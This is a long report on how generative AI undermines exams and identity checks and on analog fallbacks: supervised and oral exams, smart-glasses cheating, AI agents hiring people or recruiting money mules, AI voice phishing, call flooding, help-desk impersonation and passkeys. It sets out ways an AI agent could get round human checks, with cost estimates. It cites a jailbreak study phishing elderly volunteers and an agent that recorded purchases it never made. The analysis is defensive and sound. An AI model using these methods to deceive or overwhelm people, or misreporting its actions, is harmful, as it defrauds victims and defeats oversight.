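In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic in a supervised session. Those students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they then took without help, and the gain was still there a week later. They had little reason to let AI do the work for them, because they had to take the tests alone. A supervised exam at the end of a course gives ordinary students the same reason to use AI for learning.

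### Accountants and law applicants return to test centers

Professional bodies have moved faster than universities, perhaps because their business depends on employers trusting their exam results. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global body based in London, stopped selling most remote versions of its on-demand exams in November 2025, and since March 2026 it has held its scheduled exams in centers. It still offers remote exams in countries where it has no center. ACCA's *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams* attributes the change to concern about security "as technology evolves" and gives no count of cheating cases. A student who books a remote exam for one country and takes it in another loses the result and the fee, which discourages people from claiming to live somewhere without a center.

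The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, the main entrance test for American law schools, made a similar change in August 2026. According to *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* (Krinsky, 2026), candidates can test remotely only if they need a medical accommodation that a center cannot provide, or if they document that they live more than 180 miles or three hours from a center. A person watches each remote candidate live. LSAC promised significantly more places than it had candidates the year before.

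Krinsky cites the security and integrity of the test but gives no figures on remote misconduct. LSAC had already announced in 2025 that it would end online testing in mainland China, a decision it blamed on organized cheating. Organized groups also steal questions, which they can sell to later candidates, and photographing a screen is less risky at home than in a test center.

Both changes take up more of candidates' time. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* (2025), British students said there was one ACCA center in Northern Ireland and none in Devon and Cornwall. One student faced a 280-mile round trip, more than five and a half hours of driving at 50 miles an hour. LSAC's rule allows a trip of up to 360 miles before a candidate can ask for an exception. Still, a long journey is easier to justify for a test that someone takes a few times to enter a well-paid profession than for a change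 of bank details, and the benefits of cheating can last a whole career.

Some ACCA students planned to watch whether pass rates fell once remote exams ended, and the rates barely changed. The table shows average pass rates for the June sittings, calculated from ACCA (2025) and ACCA (2026) with each paper weighted equally.

| Level | Papers | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Knowledge | 3 | 73.3% | 75.0% |
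| Applied Skills | 6 | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Strategic Professional | 6 | 45.8% | 45.5% |

Of the 15 papers, nine had a higher pass rate in 2026, four had a lower one and two had the same. No paper's pass rate changed by more than three points.

Remote candidates may still have cheated. In June 2025 only 2,550 of 35,150 on-demand exams, about 7 percent, were remote. If cheating had raised the remote pass rate 20 percentage points above everyone else's, ending remote exams would have lowered the overall rate by about one and a half points, which is within the normal variation between sittings.

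The candidates also changed. Entries for the scheduled exams rose by 7 percent, to 119,662, and ACCA does not publish how many former remote candidates traveled to a center and how many gave up. Some remote exams may have continued, because students who had already bought remote on-demand exams could still use them until they expired. The comparison rules out only the idea that large-scale remote cheating had been inflating ACCA's pass rates. To learn more, ACCA would have to compare former remote candidates' results before and after the change.

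### Phones, calculators and smart glasses

Supervised exams work because candidates have no outside help, but small devices can give them access to it. In a typical summer, exam boards in England penalize more than 2,000 school students for having a phone or similar device in the exam room. Possession alone is an offense, so that figure doesn't show how many students used their devices to look anything up.

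Newer devices are harder to notice. Svrluga describes calculators with a built-in camera and generative AI, one of them sold with the slogan "Snap. Solve. Done.", and glasses that can read a question and supply the answer. In an experiment reported in January 2026, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology connected commercial smart glasses to a language model and gave them the final exam from a computer networks course. The glasses scored 92.5 out of 100 in half an hour, which would have put them near the top of a class of more than 100.

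Confirmed cases in real exam rooms are fewer and mostly predate this. In February 2024, a candidate in the entrance exam for Waseda University in Tokyo used smart glasses to photograph chemistry questions and posted them on X, where strangers sent back answers. One of them became suspicious and told the university. In 2025, Japanese police arrested a graduate student who arrived to take the TOEIC, an English test, under someone else's name, with smart glasses and a microphone hidden in his face mask. The organizer later voided the results of 803 people it linked to the scheme. Both schemes relied on other people for the answers, which made them easier to expose than cheating with glasses connected to an AI model, where there is no accomplice who might report the candidate.

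Camera calculators are the easiest of these devices to control, since the examiner can hand out calculators or put one on the exam computer, as the digital SAT does. Glasses are harder because many candidates need them to read the paper. Prometric, the company that runs the LSAT's test centers, inspects candidates' glasses and jewelry for hidden devices. At 20 seconds each, inspecting 200 pairs of glasses would take one person a little over an hour, or four people about 17 minutes. A university could also ask students to bring ordinary glasses. Hearing aids that connect to a phone pose the same problem, because staff can't ask a deaf student to remove them.

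Many smart glasses need a phone nearby, so keeping phones out of the exam hall disables them. Iraq, Syria and Algeria have gone further by cutting off internet access during national exams, and China has used signal jammers at its university entrance exam, the gaokao. During the 2025 gaokao, several Chinese AI companies also stopped their chatbots from answering questions from photographs. American universities cannot legally use jammers, and blocking the connection doesn't stop a small AI model stored on the phone.

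The published evidence on cheating with wearables comes almost entirely from people who were caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many were not. Examiners could measure detection rates by sending in volunteers with hidden devices and counting how many the staff catch, much as companies test their employees with simulated scam calls. For now, cheating is much harder in an exam hall where staff inspect glasses and keep phones out than at home in front of a webcam, but halls where staff only glance around are losing that advantage as the devices improve.

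### Do timed exams test the right things?

An assessment is valid to the extent that its results reflect the ability it is meant to measure. A take-home essay that AI can write has lost much of its validity, but a three-hour exam may be less valid than the essay once was, because it can't show whether a student can find sources in an archive, revise an argument over a month or debug a large program. Chirikov, whose survey documented the cheating, warns that supervised exams test only a narrow group of skills and that universities may "lose out on what we are actually trying to teach".

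Supervised assessment became a public dispute in England in November 2026, when the Office for Students (OfS), the university regulator, published its advice on AI. *Making AI work for students*, written with the charity Advance HE, draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff. It found that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard, and that detection tools are unreliable. It said that assessments that prevent students from using AI "will often be the most effective". The OfS suggested closed-book exams, presentations and other assessments in controlled conditions, but did not require any of them.

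Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, called a return to in-person exams "the worst thing we could do" (Times Higher Education, *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’*, 2026). The fuller quotation in *Kelly Coate rejects Ofqual return to in-person exams* (Turner, 2026) shows that she meant exams as a policy for a whole institution. That headline confuses the OfS with Ofqual, the schools' exam regulator. Her objection is persuasive against replacing all coursework with exams, but weaker against the OfS's actual advice, which includes presentations and oral exams and leaves the choice to universities.

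Those who want to keep unsupervised coursework also have to explain how they will know who did it. Josh Freeman of the OfS argues that a take-home essay checked with an AI detector isn't reliable evidence. He adds that such essays favor students who can pay for better AI, so exams may be fairer as well as more secure.

*Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes the University of Bath's "two lane model", in which each assessment either takes place in a closed, AI-free environment or assumes that students will use AI. The model gets rid of take-home assignments on which students may use AI for some things but not others, a restriction that cannot be enforced. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, similarly argues that protecting the integrity of assessment does not require scrapping coursework.

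The weight of each assessment matters as much as its format. If coursework and a supervised exam each count for half of a module and the pass mark is 40 out of 100, a student whose AI-written coursework scores 75 needs only 5 in the exam to pass. If she must also pass the exam itself, her coursework mark cannot make up for failing it, and the university can keep setting coursework for what students learn from doing it.

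Money limits how widely universities can use these exams. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, agrees that universities are responsible for their standards, but notes that most are working without a roadmap and have little money to invest. *The Perfect Storm*, a 2026 report by the Quality Assurance Agency, a British body that reviews university standards, found that staff were worried about getting rooms large enough for in-person exams.

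### Handwriting against typing

Handwritten exams add a validity problem, because students now do most of their writing on a keyboard. In 1997 Michael Russell and Walt Haney of Boston College gave middle school students who were used to computers the same writing tasks on paper or on screen. About 30 percent of those who wrote by hand passed, compared with 67 percent of those who typed. The students came from one school, so the gap may differ elsewhere.

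Students do best in the format they have practiced, so moving from paper to online tests can also lower scores until they adapt. When Massachusetts introduced a new state test in 2015 and 2016, some districts gave it on paper and others online. Ben Backes and James Cowan found that students who took it online scored about 0.25 standard deviations lower in English and 0.10 lower in math in the first year. In the second year the gap was about half as large in English and a third as large in math.

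An essay's format can also affect its mark. In 1994 Donald Powers and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization, had the same essays scored in both handwritten and typed versions. The typed versions received lower marks on average. Other experiments have found that markers give lower marks to untidy handwriting than to neat copies of the same text.

A university that wants to exclude AI therefore has little reason to require handwritten essays. Typing on locked-down computers in a supervised hall also removes the temptation to use AI, avoids the legibility problem and is closer to how students normally write. Handwriting still makes sense for mathematics and diagrams, and for universities that cannot afford several hundred exam computers. Everyone on a course should use the same format unless they need an adjustment, because mixing typed and handwritten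 scripts introduces differences unrelated to the subject.

### Disabled students

Most adjustments for disabled students can be made under supervision. A student with dyslexia can have extra time, one with a hand injury can type, and one who cannot see the paper can have a reader. ACCA provides such support inside its centers and doesn't offer disabled candidates a remote exam. LSAC offers one to the small number whose approved accommodations a center cannot supply. LSAC's rule is better for someone who cannot safely leave home, and its live proctoring limits the extra risk of cheating.

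Supervised exams also have an advantage for some disabled students, because nobody needs to run an AI detector on an essay written in front of an invigilator. *The Perfect Storm* reports that neurodivergent students and those who speak English as a second language are disproportionately at risk of being wrongly accused of using AI.

Oral exams are harder to adjust because speaking under pressure is part of the format. Natasha Abrahart, a physics student at the University of Bristol with severe social anxiety, died by suicide in 2018 on the day she was due to give an oral presentation. A court ruled in 2022 that the university had discriminated against her by failing to adjust its oral assessments, and the High Court upheld the ruling in 2024. British law does not require universities to lower a genuine standard of competence, but the judges found that speaking was only Bristol's method of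 assessing her laboratory work. A course that uses oral exams to catch AI cheating would also face the question of whether speaking is part of the competence it tests, and should have another supervised format ready, such as written answers to the examiner's questions in a quiet room.

### Oral exams by people and by machines

Oral exams are hard to cheat on with AI because students cannot prepare for every follow-up question, but they take a lot of staff time. If two examiners spend 20 minutes with each of 300 students, the exam takes 200 staff hours, not counting breaks or record-keeping. Staff quoted in *The Perfect Storm* said this limited how far they could move away from essays.

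Oral exams are also less reliable than they seem to examiners. Reliability measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistent results would be if students took a similar exam again. High-stakes exams usually aim for at least 0.8. In a 2005 review of medical exams, Cees van der Vleuten and Lambert Schuwirth put the reliability of a one-hour oral exam at about 0.5, compared with about 0.6 for an hour of multiple-choice questions. Oral exams reached 0.8 only after about four hours. At that length, examining 300 students would take 1,200 hours, even with only one examiner per exam.

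A student's result in an oral exam depends partly on which topics come up, since an examiner can cover only a few in an hour, and partly on how strict the examiner is. Several short interviews with different examiners therefore work better than one long one.

Checking authorship is easier than ranking students. An examiner who asks a student about her own essay needs to learn only whether she understands it, and most people who wrote an essay can discuss it for ten minutes. A university could also interview a random sample of students. With 300 essays, interviewing one student in ten for 15 minutes each takes under eight hours, and anyone who submits an AI-written essay has a 10 percent chance of having to explain it. A nervous student can do badly when discussing her own work, so a poor interview should lead to a supervised retest instead of a penalty.

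AI can also conduct the interview. In late 2025 Panos Ipeirotis, of New York University's business school, used a voice agent built with ElevenLabs, whose software Barrington and colleagues used to clone voices. The agent examined 36 students for an average of 25 minutes each, asking about their projects and a case from the course. The total cost was about $15, or 42 cents per student. Three language models graded the transcripts separately, then read one another's assessments and revised their own, which brought their marks closer together.

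In the first version, the agent sometimes asked several questions at once, and when it was supposed to choose a case at random it gave most students the same one. In a survey afterward, 83 percent of students found the exam more stressful than a written one, and only 13 percent preferred it, but 70 percent agreed that it tested what they understood. Agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than agreement with experienced human examiners, because the models may share biases.

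The students took the exam on their own computers, so another AI could in principle have listened and suggested answers. Holding the exam in a supervised room would remove most of that risk, and the agent would still save staff time. With 30 soundproof booths, 300 students could each have a 25-minute exam in a little over four hours, and a few supervisors could watch all the booths.

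## AI agents that hire, persuade or overwhelm people

The simplest argument for analog fallbacks is that software has no body, so a step that requires someone to appear, sign or collect something in person should remain effective however capable AI becomes. For example, a voice agent can examine 36 students for $15, but it cannot take an exam in a hall for one of them.

An AI agent can get around an analog fallback through the people involved. It can pay someone to appear in person, talk an employee or a customer into helping, or place so many calls that the staff who run the fallback can't keep up. So far the evidence is strongest for persuasion and weakest for overwhelming staff with calls.

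### Hiring someone with a body

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands. An agent searches worker profiles or posts a task through a software interface, and the site holds the payment until the work is done. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Its suggested errands include collecting a package and inspecting a storefront.

Registrations on RentAHuman are weak evidence of use. *RentAHuman*, a profile of the company by the startup investor Y Combinator, repeats the founder's claim that it reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, which is 4 cents per user per month. heise online's *Rent a human* reports that people as well as agents write the requests, and that some are nonsense that probably serves to feed the hype.

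Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks that were publicly visible on February 20. These offered 12,049 places, because one task can ask hundreds of people to follow the same social media account. Workers had filled 0.8 or 2.4 percent of the places, depending on which of the paper's conflicting figures is right. Of the 37 tasks listed as completed, 35 showed no worker. One researcher followed an Instagram page as a task required and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

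About a third of the tasks (99) came through interfaces meant for programs, though people can use them too. The site labeled all 99 requesters "human", so workers could not tell whether a person or a program was hiring them.

The site was busier by May 31. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine requests for work there, 404 of which the requesters had already cancelled. Only 72 carried a label linking the requester to an agent or bot, and these came from 20 displayed names. Two rival sites had one listing in total.

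Some of the February tasks were plainly fraudulent. One offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Another offered $60 an hour for a native English speaker to pose as someone else in job interviews and daily team meetings. Only 14 of the 303 tasks required a worker to be in a particular place, so requesters mostly wanted workers' identities or accounts.

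RentAHuman therefore shows that people will apply for such work, but not that an agent can rely on them to do it. Agents also don't need the site to hire people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) points out that an agent with a credit card or a login can use ordinary freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork.

### Recruiting money mules

Fraudsters were hiring people long before AI agents could. Some money mules, for example, have answered what looked like an advertisement for a job processing payments from home. In an operation that Europol coordinated in 2023, police identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, about 23 mules per recruiter, and arrested 1,013 people.

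AI can already do much of a recruiter's work. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a café that the startup Andon Labs set up for AI agents to run. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Recruiting money mules takes roughly the same skills and does not require a legal employer, a role Andon Labs fills for the staff its agents choose.

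Managing the people afterwards is harder. Another Andon agent, which took orders from about 25 journalists, lost track of several and recorded purchases it had not made. A fraudster whose agent made the same mistake with money mules would not know who was holding his money.

Criminal groups seem to divide the work in the same way. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from compounds in Southeast Asia that run romance-baiting scams, in which a fake friend or lover steers the victim into a fraudulent investment. In one division of about 300 people, 87 percent of staff did scripted chat, which the researchers consider ready for automation. Senior staff handled the final demand for money and the laundering, which insiders called too critical to hand to software.

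If AI takes over only the recruiting, the saving on each attempt is modest. Suppose a recruiter spends five hours, at $20 an hour, finding and instructing a mule, who charges $200 to visit a branch. If AI cuts the recruiting cost from $100 to $5, the attempt costs $205 instead of $300. For a $5,000 theft, the success rate needed to break even falls from 6 percent to 4.1 percent. Nearly all of the remaining cost is the mule's fee, which better AI doesn't lower.

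### The evidence an accomplice leaves

A hired person leaves far more evidence than a phone call. A branch has camera footage, a signature and a copy of an identity document, and a hiring site has the listing, the messages and a payment record. Requesters often want proof too. In YeckehZaare's sample, they asked for photos in 37 percent of listings, something that identified the worker in 31 percent and evidence of location in 11 percent. An investigator who obtained those files would know who did the job and often where.

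It is harder to trace the fraudster through the worker, because displayed names on the site are not verified accounts and some requesters pay in cryptocurrency. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that an AI agent has no legal identity, so its contract with a worker has to belong to the developer, the account's owner or the platform. The owner is the obvious person to look for, but a fraudster may have opened the account in someone else's name.

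The worker may also be innocent. Krook argues that a hired person's criminal liability probably depends on what they knew, and an agent can divide a job so that nobody it hires sees the whole. The strongest protection a physical step offers is the risk of arrest, which won't deter someone who doesn't know she is committing fraud.

The same ignorance can help bank staff detect the fraud. A recruit who thinks she has a real job may answer truthfully if a clerk asks whether someone is paying her to open the account. Such questions take a minute, and most identity-checking software would not include them.

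Hiring sites could also screen their listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to WhatsApp, and applied them to the 303 tasks. The rules flagged 52, only one of them harmless. But the researchers had read and labeled the tasks before writing them, and a careful requester could reword a listing to get past the rules.

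### Persuading the person who decides

An AI agent that can persuade the person responsible for an analog check doesn't need to hire anyone to get past it. Even a well-designed check depends on someone's judgment, such as a clerk's decision about whether a request needs a call-back or a teller's decision about whether a customer's story makes sense.

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,100 American adults who heard a recording of a scam call or read a transcript. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5 percent said they would or might comply. The rate reached 36 percent when a cloned voice played a sister in distress. The best AI voices did about as well as human callers. People who found the caller persuasive were the most likely to comply, whether or not they thought the voice was human.

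These answers are about a recording, with no money at stake. A real call about one's own sister would be more frightening, but sending money is also harder than saying "maybe" in a survey. In 2024, Figueiredo and colleagues tested live conversations with ViKing, an automated caller. Some of their 240 participants gave it sensitive information even though the researchers had explicitly warned them about phone scams.

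Ordinary scams already work on many people. Scimex's *How vulnerable are older people to online scams?* describes a staged scam that did not rely on AI. Researchers posing as a fictitious government agency contacted 644 people, with an average age of 85.6, about a supposed data leak. Some 16.4 percent fell for it and another 15.1 percent engaged but were skeptical. The near match with the survey's 16.5 percent is a coincidence, since the survey counted what people said they might do rather than what they did.

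AI-written emails were less effective in one test with older people. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 emails to 108 senior volunteers. Twelve people clicked a link, which is 11 percent of the volunteers and 4.5 percent of the emails. In the 2024 experiment with personalized messages, 54 percent of recipients clicked. The later emails used general templates, such as an offer of free coffee, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email. One man who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently nearly lost money in a real scam before his bank declined the transaction.

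Personal detail seems to explain part of the gap. In the user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, participants rated AI-written emails based on social media posts as slightly more realistic than phishing emails from an industry archive (4.17 against 3.77). The more personalized an AI-written email was, the less suspicious participants found it. The study measured ratings rather than clicks, but the results are consistent with this explanation.

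Scams that develop over days suit AI even better. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people exchange WhatsApp messages for a week with two partners, a human and an AI agent posing as one. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46 percent of participants (about ten people) and the humans with 18 percent (about four). Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

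With so few participants, the real gap could easily be smaller. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps, and the humans were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. But the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

In a larger experiment from 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 1,242 Americans take a quiz with money at stake while a person or a language model tried to steer them toward a right or wrong answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding, yet the model persuaded more people, including when its answer was wrong and cost the quiz taker money.

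None of these experiments tested the people who run analog fallbacks. A payments clerk has a written rule and a colleague to ask, and the caller isn't posing as a relative in trouble, so she should be harder to persuade than a family member or a lonely stranger. She also deals with urgent requests every day, and nobody has published how often an AI caller can talk someone in her position out of a call-back. Companies could measure this by using AI callers in the simulated scam calls that some already make to their own staff.

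The ViKing result suggests that warning staff is not enough. A payment system that does not release money until a second person has recorded the call-back is harder for a persuasive caller to get around, because the clerk cannot make an exception even if she wants to.

### What persuasion costs

Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human scam caller paid at US wages loses $27 an hour, while the three most cost-effective AI voices earn between $1 and $3 an hour. Building the system costs about $16,000, which one line running continuously would take 226 to 655 days to recover. A fraudster running 100 lines at once, with enough people to call, would recover it within a week.

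Scammers may still prefer human labor for long text conversations, since insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers cost less than access to language models. Falling model prices will probably reverse that, and police raids on scam compounds would speed up the change.

A successful scam call also gives the software someone who can act in person. The victim goes to the bank branch herself, unpaid and with no reason to fear arrest. Unlike a money mule, she is likely to become a witness once she understands what has happened, and she can show the police messages and phone numbers. By then someone has usually collected the money, and that courier or account holder may be the only accomplice the police can find.

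### Flooding the fallback

In 2010 the FBI warned that thieves were tying up victims' phones with automated calls so that banks could not reach them to verify transfers. A Florida dentist had lost about $400,000 from his retirement account while his phones rang constantly. Those calls played a recording, so anyone who answered could recognize it and hang up. An AI agent can hold a plausible conversation, so it also takes up the time of the person who answers.

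Suppose a credit union has ten phone staff who each handle six calls an hour, and customers normally make 45 calls an hour. An attacker adds 60 automated calls an hour at 30 cents each, spending $18 an hour. Staff can answer only 60 of the 105 calls, so the queue grows by 45 every hour. After four hours, 180 callers are waiting, which is three hours' work. Some of them will hang up, and managers will be tempted to shorten the security checks for the rest.

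The 2026 evidence that this is happening comes from vendors. Rivner (2026), the chief executive of Refine, which sells software that handles banks' fraud alerts, writes that criminals target hundreds of US banks and credit unions every week through their customers. He says they pick small institutions because those are easier to overwhelm, and that the load comes more from the alerts and panicked customers that follow thousands of simultaneous scam calls than from fake callers. He gives no data and recommends replacing phone verification with automated checks of the kind his company sells.

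AI callers can imitate customers and use up support capacity, according to *The agentic caller always rings at scale* (McConvey, 2026), a Biometric Update article on the views of Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection. Biometric Update and Reality Defender both profit from the fear of flooded phone lines, but a bank can test the claim cheaply by sampling its recorded calls and counting how many came from synthetic voices and led to no genuine business.

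Rivner's more practical suggestion is to work out in advance how many alerts it takes for manual review to break down. At the credit union above, 15 extra calls an hour use up all the spare capacity and cost the attacker $4.50.

Appointment books are even easier to fill because a booking takes no staff time. In Britain, resellers have used bots to book driving tests and sold the slots to learners for as much as £500, against an official fee of £62. In November 2025 the government announced that only learners would be able to book. To make a profit, the resellers needed real learners to turn up, but someone who wanted to close a benefits office to the public could book every slot and send nobody.

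A walk-in queue is much harder to flood. An attacker would have to spend $2,500 a day to put 100 people in it at $25 each, the median price per worker in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, and every worker would pass the office's cameras. Filling 100 online appointments costs almost nothing and leaves only computer records, which may not identify anyone. An office that relies on bookings should therefore keep some places for walk-ins.

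The effect of a flood of calls depends mostly on what staff do when they cannot complete the check. If a company holds every unverified payment, an attacker can only delay payments. If managers waive the call-back after an hour in the queue, the attacker can use the flood to steal. Companies are also less vulnerable to flooding than banks because their own clerks place the calls. To block a call-back, an attacker would have to tie up the supplier's phone or the clerk's time, and flooding the company's customer service line would do neither.

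Holding everything works less well for a benefits agency, because its claimants may need the money that week. The agency can instead set aside staff and a separate phone line for the people it has asked to verify themselves, so a flood of new callers does not push them back in the queue.

### Which fallbacks rely on AI's limits

The table ranks the main fallbacks by how much they depend on what AI cannot do, from least to most. The ranking is a judgment, since no experiment has compared the fallbacks.

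| Fallback | Relies on AI having no body | Relies on AI being unpersuasive | What an accomplice would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper ballot with an audit | Hardly | Hardly | Get into sealed storage and alter enough ballots |
| Supervised exam | Partly | Hardly | Know the subject and resemble the candidate |
| Call-back | No | Partly | Answer the right phone |
| Visit | Heavily | Heavily | Turn up |

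A paper ballot would protect the count just as well against an AI system far more capable than today's. A fixed rule determines when the audit stops, so officials have few decisions that a persuasive caller could influence. People still have to guard the ballots, and a robot or a hired burglar could in principle break a seal. To change the result of a large election, either would have to do this in many places without changing the number of ballots.

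Smart glasses can bring AI into the exam hall, so a supervised exam relies more on staff inspecting glasses than on AI's inability to attend in person. Hiring a stand-in is less of a threat than at a bank, because the stand-in has to be good at the subject, and people who can pass a professional exam charge more than $25. Persuasion hardly matters, since an invigilator decides little beyond whether a candidate is breaking the rules.

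AI with a body would be no better at defeating a call-back, because the check does not depend on physical presence. Persuasion is the greater threat, and a payment system that enforces the call only stops a clerk from skipping it. It does not help if the person called has been deceived. More persuasive AI will therefore probably weaken call-backs for payments that a deceived executive has approved himself before it weakens those for changed supplier details, because a supplier can confirm its own account number without judging anyone's story.

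Requiring a visit to the bank stops remote software but not a willing person, whether a mule or a victim, and it protects existing accounts better than new ones. The bank can compare anyone claiming to be an existing customer with a photo it took earlier, so a hired stand-in has to look like the customer. The bank has no earlier photo of a recruit who opens a new account in her own name, so it has to watch afterward for signs that someone else controls the account, such as a login from another country or large sums that arrive and leave the same day.

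## Weak fallbacks and the cryptographic alternative

A fraudster who cannot pass a check, hire someone to pass it or talk a clerk out of it can still claim that the check doesn't work for him, perhaps because he has lost his phone or the app keeps crashing. Honest people have these problems every day, so every organization needs another way to let them in. If that way is easier to fake than the ordinary one, fraudsters will ask for it.

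Cryptographic keys, which many security specialists see as the answer to deepfakes because nobody can imitate them, largely solve the problem for logging in. But people lose keys, and someone has to decide who gets the first key and who gets a replacement. Those decisions often rely on a phone call or a visit.

### Asking for the weaker check

In a downgrade attack, an attacker forces a system to use a weaker alternative procedure and then attacks that procedure. The term comes from network security. Two computers setting up an encrypted connection first agree on a protocol both support, and an attacker who interferes at that moment can make them use an old one. In 2014 Google researchers showed that an attacker could push web browsers back to a protocol from 1996 and exploit a flaw in it to read parts of the traffic.

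Attackers can often get people to use a weaker login method just by asking. Of the 100 most popular websites, all that accepted hardware keys (small devices that prove a login cryptographically) in 2021 also let users choose another method, according to *Is FIDO2 Passwordless Authentication a Hype or for Real?* (2022). Enis Ulqinaku and colleagues exploited this with a fake Google login page that steered people with hardware keys toward a weaker method. In their experiment, 55 percent of participants fell for it, and the researchers judged another 35 percent potentially susceptible.

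Suppose an impostor has a 0.1 percent chance of getting through a company's login page and a 5 percent chance of persuading its help desk to reset the password for the same account. If the company makes the login ten times harder to break, the impostor still has a 5 percent chance, because he can call the help desk instead. A fallback must therefore be at least as hard for an impostor to pass as the check it replaces.

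How hard a check is to beat depends partly on the cost of trying and the risk of arrest. Suppose an account is worth $5,000 and a bank clerk accepts 14 percent of impostors, as the Sydney passport officers did. If a visit costs the fraudster $200 and carries a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 penalty, he loses $500 on average. If he instead makes a 50-cent call to a help desk that accepts only 5 percent of impostors, he gains about $250 on average. The visit is therefore the stronger check, even though the clerk accepts a larger share of impostors.

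An organization can also make a weak fallback less rewarding to attack. If a customer who resets a password by phone can see her balance but cannot pay anyone new for three days, an impostor gains little from the reset, and the real customer has time to notice it.

### Password resets at the help desk

Company help desks reset passwords for employees they have never met, often by phone. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that the bureau and allied agencies updated in July 2025, describes how the criminal group of that name exploits this. Its members first call to learn what a help desk requires for a reset. They then collect that information about one employee through more calls, social media and leaked databases. Finally, they call posing as that employee and ask the desk to reset the password or move the login codes to a new phone.

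Two American casino companies, Caesars Entertainment and MGM Resorts, disclosed intrusions in September 2023. Caesars blamed a social engineering attack on an outsourced IT support vendor in its *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing to the US securities regulator. The intruder copied Caesars' loyalty program database, including the driver's license or Social Security numbers of many members. Fortune (2023) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Caesars paid the hackers tens of millions of dollars and that the same group attacked MGM.

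MGM estimated that the hack cost it $100 million in profit (Palmeri, 2023, *MGM Resort's devastating computer hacking*). The popular claim that one ten-minute call to the help desk was enough to breach the company comes from a post on X by vx-underground, a site that collects malware, according to Stay Safe Online's *MGM Data Breach Linked to Vishing*. MGM's public filings do not confirm it, according to BTW Media. The claim fits the method the FBI describes, but the Caesars filing is better evidence that criminals get in through outsourced support.

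The British retailer Marks & Spencer lost more in a cyberattack that it expected to cut its operating profit by £300 million. Intruders got in on April 17, 2025, and the company noticed two days later, according to the Irish Examiner's *M&S says April cyberattack caused by 'sophisticated impersonation' of third-party*. The chairman, Archie Norman, told members of Parliament that someone had impersonated one of the company's third-party users. A commentary from King's College London says a contractor's support desk apparently reset the password of an administrator's account, though the company has been less specific in public.

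None of these accounts mentions a cloned voice, and the callers may not have needed one. Staff at an outsourced help desk don't know what the employee sounds like, so any confident, fluent caller will do. With AI, criminals who don't speak the language well can make such calls, and one person can place many at once.

The 2026 evidence that this is happening on help desks is thin. Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, reports a Gartner survey in which 41 percent of chief information security officers said deepfake attacks had hit their organizations in the past year. That figure isn't specific to help desks, and it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. Imber (2026) argues in *Your Service Desk Agents Can't Out-Talk an AI* that agents can no longer protect a company by listening for warning signs. This is consistent with the experiments on voice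 clones, but Imber writes for Specops, a security vendor. Public reports rarely, if ever, name a company that lost an account because a cloned voice fooled its help desk.

Faces may be a bigger problem than voices. A help desk that compares a caller on video with a staff photo gives a face-swapping program a specific face to imitate. CaraComp's *Deepfake Technology and Synthetic Media Hijack Help Desks* (2026) recommends requiring approval on a separate device that the company already trusts. This doesn't work for an employee who has lost all her devices, which is what an impostor will claim.

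In that case, the help desk can hang up and call the employee's number in the personnel file, as long as nobody has changed it recently. It can also ask her manager to confirm the request through the manager's own login, or have her collect a new key at an office with her staff card. She could lose a day's work to these steps. A company could reserve the strictest checks for administrators, whose accounts give an intruder far more access than a shop assistant's would.

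### How a passkey works

Passkeys and hardware keys remove the face and the voice from the login. Both use a pair of linked numbers, a private key that signs messages and a public key that checks the signatures. Knowing the public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature. For a bank customer, the process has four steps.

1. When she enrolls, her phone creates a new pair of keys for that bank. It stores the private key and sends the bank the public one.
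2. Each time she logs in, the bank's server sends a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
3. She unlocks the phone with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN. The phone signs the challenge along with data that identify the website making the request.
4. The server checks the signature with the public key and lets her in.

A copied face doesn't get a remote attacker past a passkey, because the face only unlocks the customer's phone, which he doesn't have, and the bank never sees it. A recording of an earlier login fails because each login uses a new challenge. A fake website fails because the browser ties each passkey to the real site's address and, unlike with a one-time code, the customer has nothing to type on the wrong page.

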